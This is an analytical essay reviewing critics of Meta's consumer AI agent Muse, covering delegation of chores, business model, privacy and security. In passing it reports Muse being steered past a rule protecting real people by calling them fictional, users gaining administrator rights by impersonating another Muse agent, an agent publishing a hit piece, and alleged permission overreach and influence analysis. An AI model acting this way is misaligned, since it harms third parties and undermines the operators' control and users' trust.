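Vanniall was looking for a failure and steered Muse towards one, so her test can't show how often this happens to ordinary users. But Cole describes the prompting as light. A rule that protects real people also does little good if Muse can get around it by calling them fictional. A reviewer who gave Muse only errands would not have found this failure.

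## Critics who argued against the idea of Muse

Some critics would have objected to Muse even if it had done every errand perfectly. They think people should do these errands themselves, or that Meta is the wrong company to hold the data an agent needs. A successful grocery order is evidence only against a third complaint, that Muse doesn't work. All three complaints appear together in several articles.

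### Mike Moore's verdict

The harshest headline was on Moore's TechRadar article, published on 12 September, four days after the launch. It described Muse as "a work accessory designed by people who don't do real work". The subtitle adds that Muse wants to "take the life out of your life".

TechRadar tagged the article as opinion, which doesn't show whether the writer has used Muse. The headline is a judgement of Muse's designers, not of an errand that went wrong. The article therefore can't be treated as a repeat of Tan's test with the opposite result.

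Other writers argued in more detail about what counts as real work, and about what people lose when they hand it over.

### The life Meta has in mind

In an August essay, Zuckerberg described an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf". Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune that his examples included working while its user slept, lifted weights or baked cookies with a daughter. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes a more ambitious post from late September, in which Alexandr Wang wrote that people rarely voice their dreams, such as opening a bakery or spending more time with their families. He said Muse would solve whatever problems it could until only "the wanting and the dreaming" remained for the human.

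This assumes that most people have a lot of tasks that software could do, and that these tasks keep them from the bakery. Two critics compared those assumptions with their own lives.

In *Am I too boring to need an AI agent?* (Broderick, 2026), Ryan Broderick describes setting aside a day to play with Muse. Broderick runs a small business, eats out a lot and has two inboxes that each receive around 100 emails a day, so Muse should have had plenty to do. When Broderick asked what it could do, Muse requested permission to read and change Broderick's Google accounts, then offered to shop or book a dinner. Broderick didn't need any of this badly enough to risk a deleted file or an invented email, and eventually gave up. The app's suggestions evidently didn't solve the problem of not knowing what to ask for in Broderick's case, although Siegler thought they had solved it.

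Heer's to-do list was mostly housework. Heer noted that Muse could phone someone to do the repairs, but that this would cost much more than doing them without help. Heer also watched two YouTube demonstrations, in which most of the tasks involved buying something. One of Meta's own examples, about someone locked out of their car in Croatia, did appeal to Heer.

The hands-on reviews partly counter Broderick's criticism. Ulanoff and Radochia didn't know they needed help with email until Muse found messages they had missed, and someone who gets 200 emails a day has probably missed a few too. But finding missed emails is a much smaller achievement than helping someone open a bakery. An inbox digest may free a few minutes, but most people who want to open a bakery lack money or experience.

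The tests of family chores partly support the complaint about real work. Muse failed at everything involving children in the September writer's test, but it helped Caswell's household.

### What people lose by delegating

In *Meta's New A.I. Agent For Losers*, Rusty Foster (2026) made the fullest case against handing over such tasks. Foster relied on Tan's review and Allison Johnson's in The Verge, and concluded that even the successes they reported were unimpressive.

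Foster's results include several failures. Muse found a duplicate subscription for Tan but couldn't buy movie or baseball tickets. It emailed a landscaper and a junk remover for Johnson but couldn't order a $7 part for an espresso machine or change a security system subscription. The most enthusiastic prominent review therefore includes the same trouble with purchases that is listed in the set.

Foster's argument starts with a branch that fell in Johnson's backyard. Foster thinks most adults could deal with it. They might learn to use a chainsaw, befriend a neighbor who helps, or find a professional to call the next time. Someone who gives the job to Muse gets none of this. Foster then looked at the chores on a whiteboard at home and concluded, in a passage Heer quotes, "*this is my life*". If life consists of such tasks, a person who gave them all to a computer would have little left.

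Foster is glad that a washing machine cuts laundry from six hours to ten minutes, but then needs a reason why the laundry can go to a machine and the branch can't. One possible reason is the time saved, though avoiding ten minutes on hold with an insurer saves little. A better reason is what the person would get from doing the task. Hardly anyone gains anything from waiting on hold, but Tan called buying secondhand ceramic bowls a favorite pastime, and Muse offered to take that over too.

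Radochia's eBay searches fall somewhere in between. Muse did the looking, which many collectors enjoy, and Radochia did the choosing.

Foster also assumes a reader who can do the chore. The article includes a well-known tweet mocking a post about how stressful Halloween costumes are for people with ADHD. But without Muse, people who put off phone calls for weeks, for whatever reason, would probably leave the branch where it fell rather than take a chainsaw to it themselves.

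Johnson provided the best evidence for Foster's side. After clearing errands with Muse in the morning, Johnson spent the next few hours chatting with it about the yard and camping trips that probably wouldn't happen, and regretted not going outside on a beautiful September day. This was only one afternoon, but most reviewers reported the time Muse saved them and not how they used it.

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected to Wang's post on similar grounds. He called it dystopian, arguing that life is worthwhile because we make and do things as well as want them. Reece (2026), who quotes the reply, read Wang more charitably, as wanting to free people from busywork to do the work that matters. Either reading could come true, depending on what users hand over to Muse. Tan's use of Muse does not fit Gruber's worry, because Tan let it wait on hold but spoke to the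 insurer personally.

### Whether anyone wants to be a manager

Broderick doubts that the general public wants to manage a team of assistants, even if technology executives do. Foster joked that Muse is for people who would pay $20 to $100 a month to be "a middle manager of their own lives", and compared using it to swinging a second hammer. Foster's price is wrong for most users, since Muse has a generous free tier. Hands-on tests can check the complaint about management.

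The reviews suggest that whether Muse saves effort depends on the task. A single errand, like those PYMNTS tried, can easily take more effort to explain and supervise than to do, but a job that repeats twice a day, like Radochia's eBay search, soon saves more effort than it took to explain.

The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Broderick quotes, declined help for a different reason. He wants to do the chore and complain about it, so no improvement to Muse would change his mind.

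### Who made the phone calls

A human may have made the call to the dental insurer, the most striking result in Tan's review. AV Club's *Surprise, Meta's latest AI gimmick is just underpaid humans*, published the same day as the review, reported that Meta was using human workers for phone calls that its agent supposedly made. Broderick, citing the news site 404 Media, wrote more cautiously that Muse "may be" using people in a call center. According to Foster, Tan had mentioned that only a limited number of users could use the call feature.

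None of this establishes who phoned Anthem Dental. If a person did, the call isn't evidence that Muse can pass an identity check, and a stranger learned Tan's member ID and the answer to a security question. Tan would still have avoided the wait, but by unknowingly delegating the errand to a call center worker.

Meta would also find it hard to provide human callers for free on a large scale. If one in a hundred of Muse's 10 million users asked for a ten-minute call each day, the calls would take almost 17,000 hours a day. That would require more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. A reviewer's good experience with the feature in September would therefore be a poor guide to what everyone else could expect.

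### Karl Bode's three kinds of complaint

Bode's article of 29 September was angrier and broader than Foster's. It combined complaints about Meta's past, AI agents in general and Muse, and relied on other people's reports and posts for evidence.

Bode described Meta as a company with a long history of terrible choices and a chief executive whom nobody can fire, and linked to articles about Facebook's role in the genocide in Myanmar and in fuelling ethnic violence. Those articles bear on whether Meta can be relied on to prevent harm, but they concern what spread on Facebook, not how Meta handled private data. Bode also pointed to the lack of regulation of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which is a problem far beyond Meta.

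Bode's evidence about agents in general is thinner. Bode linked to a Reddit post about agencies selling poor AI-made websites and to a blogger's account of an agent that published a hit piece about the blogger. Neither example involved Muse. They show that people can use agents badly and that an agent can harm someone who never asked for its help, but not how often either happens.

Bode had much better evidence about Muse's security. Ars Technica reported a "zero-day" flaw in Muse on Macs, meaning one that becomes known before the maker has fixed it. A hacker could use it to take over the Muse app and spy on the user. The security researcher Patrick Wardle thought it was as if Meta's developers hadn't considered security at all. Meta's safeguards in the cloud would do little about a flaw on the user's Mac. Muse's success at errands such as ordering groceries doesn't answer this complaint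 either, because it doesn't show that the app is secure.

Bode also cited posts by people who got Muse to give them full administrator rights on the cloud computer it runs on by pretending to be another Muse agent. If the posts are accurate, Muse is easy to fool. However, Meta says it designed the computer to confine an agent with such rights. The posts would be much more damaging if someone had also got past Sentinel or reached another user's data.

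Bode exaggerated some of the other examples in retelling them. Bode wrote that Muse sold "a bunch" of the YouTuber Matt Robb's belongings too cheaply. Freedom of the Press Foundation described what appears to be the same case, but mentioned only a keyboard. Bode also generalized Aten's complaint in Inc. into a claim that Muse often ignores all permissions, which one disputed incident can't support.

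Bode's claim that Muse doesn't work well is too broad, because Radochia kept using it for email scans and searches into November. The claim is fairer for bookings and purchases. In *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, Wright (2026) found in October that Muse still got stuck on basic travel tasks.

### Whether Meta should hold the data

Reece found the promise of less busywork appealing but worried about "delegating so much power to Meta". Someone with this worry could still use another company's agent or run OpenClaw at home. Foster's argument about chores applies to every agent, though Foster clearly also dislikes the idea of handing one's life over to "a computer owned by Mark Zuckerberg".

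The reporting in October made distrust of Meta easier to defend. Paul Walsh's summary of Time's investigation, in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (Walsh, 2026), adds that Muse updates its profiles of people hourly and that internal instructions show it analysing how to influence individuals. "Influence" could mean choosing a good moment for a reminder or persuading someone to spend money, but Walsh assumes the worse meaning in the title.

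A week later, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that sensitive chat logs had become publicly visible and that finding them took no hacking skill. Meta could fully keep its promise about advertising and still expose users' information this way.

Users can weigh these risks against the help they get, but their friends and relatives bear the risks without the help, and a reviewer who likes Muse can't speak for them. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, pointed out that data from Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed Muse's memory of other people's contacts. In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, also objected to the scale of Meta's data collection.

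### Who would profit

At Meta's Connect conference in September, Zuckerberg said Muse would make its users money and that Meta expected to "profit by taking a small fee from transactions". Reece considered this a big change for a company that lives on advertising. An agent funded by fees, unlike a social network funded by ads, doesn't need to keep people looking at the screen. Reece still thought the new business model made privacy even more important.

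Heer saw the fee as another company taking a cut, and imagined paying about $50 for a disappointing sandwich ordered through Muse and a delivery app. Heer suspected that Muse would be most useful to people with plenty of disposable income.

The fee would also give Meta a reason to prefer errands that end in a purchase. A hypothetical 3% fee would earn Meta $4.50 on a $150 suitcase and nothing when Muse tells someone to cancel a subscription. Muse helped some September testers save money, but Meta was giving it away to attract users, so their results don't show how Muse would behave once Meta depended on the fees.

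### The future or a mirage

On 22 September, the technology journalist Casey Newton asked in *Muse is having a moment* whether consumer agents are "the future — or a mirage" (Newton, 2026). Heer quotes a separate article about Connect in which Newton described Muse as a friendlier version of OpenClaw, which Newton had used for "a few confusing days".

Newton's question is different from whether Muse is good for people, since plenty of harmful products have lasted. Broderick noted that The Wall Street Journal had called Muse an instant hit and that Meta's share price was soaring. Thompson saw Meta's good-enough free assistant as a sign that the expensive race to build better models might be reaching its limit. Broderick thought this argument made agents sound more stable than they are, partly because Amazon had just blocked Muse from the only online shopping Broderick might have trusted it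 with.

If consumer agents fail, the main reason may be that shops refuse to sell to them, rather than any weakness in the AI models. A smarter model wouldn't fix that, so the talks between Amazon and Meta could matter more to Muse's future than the next version of Muse Spark.
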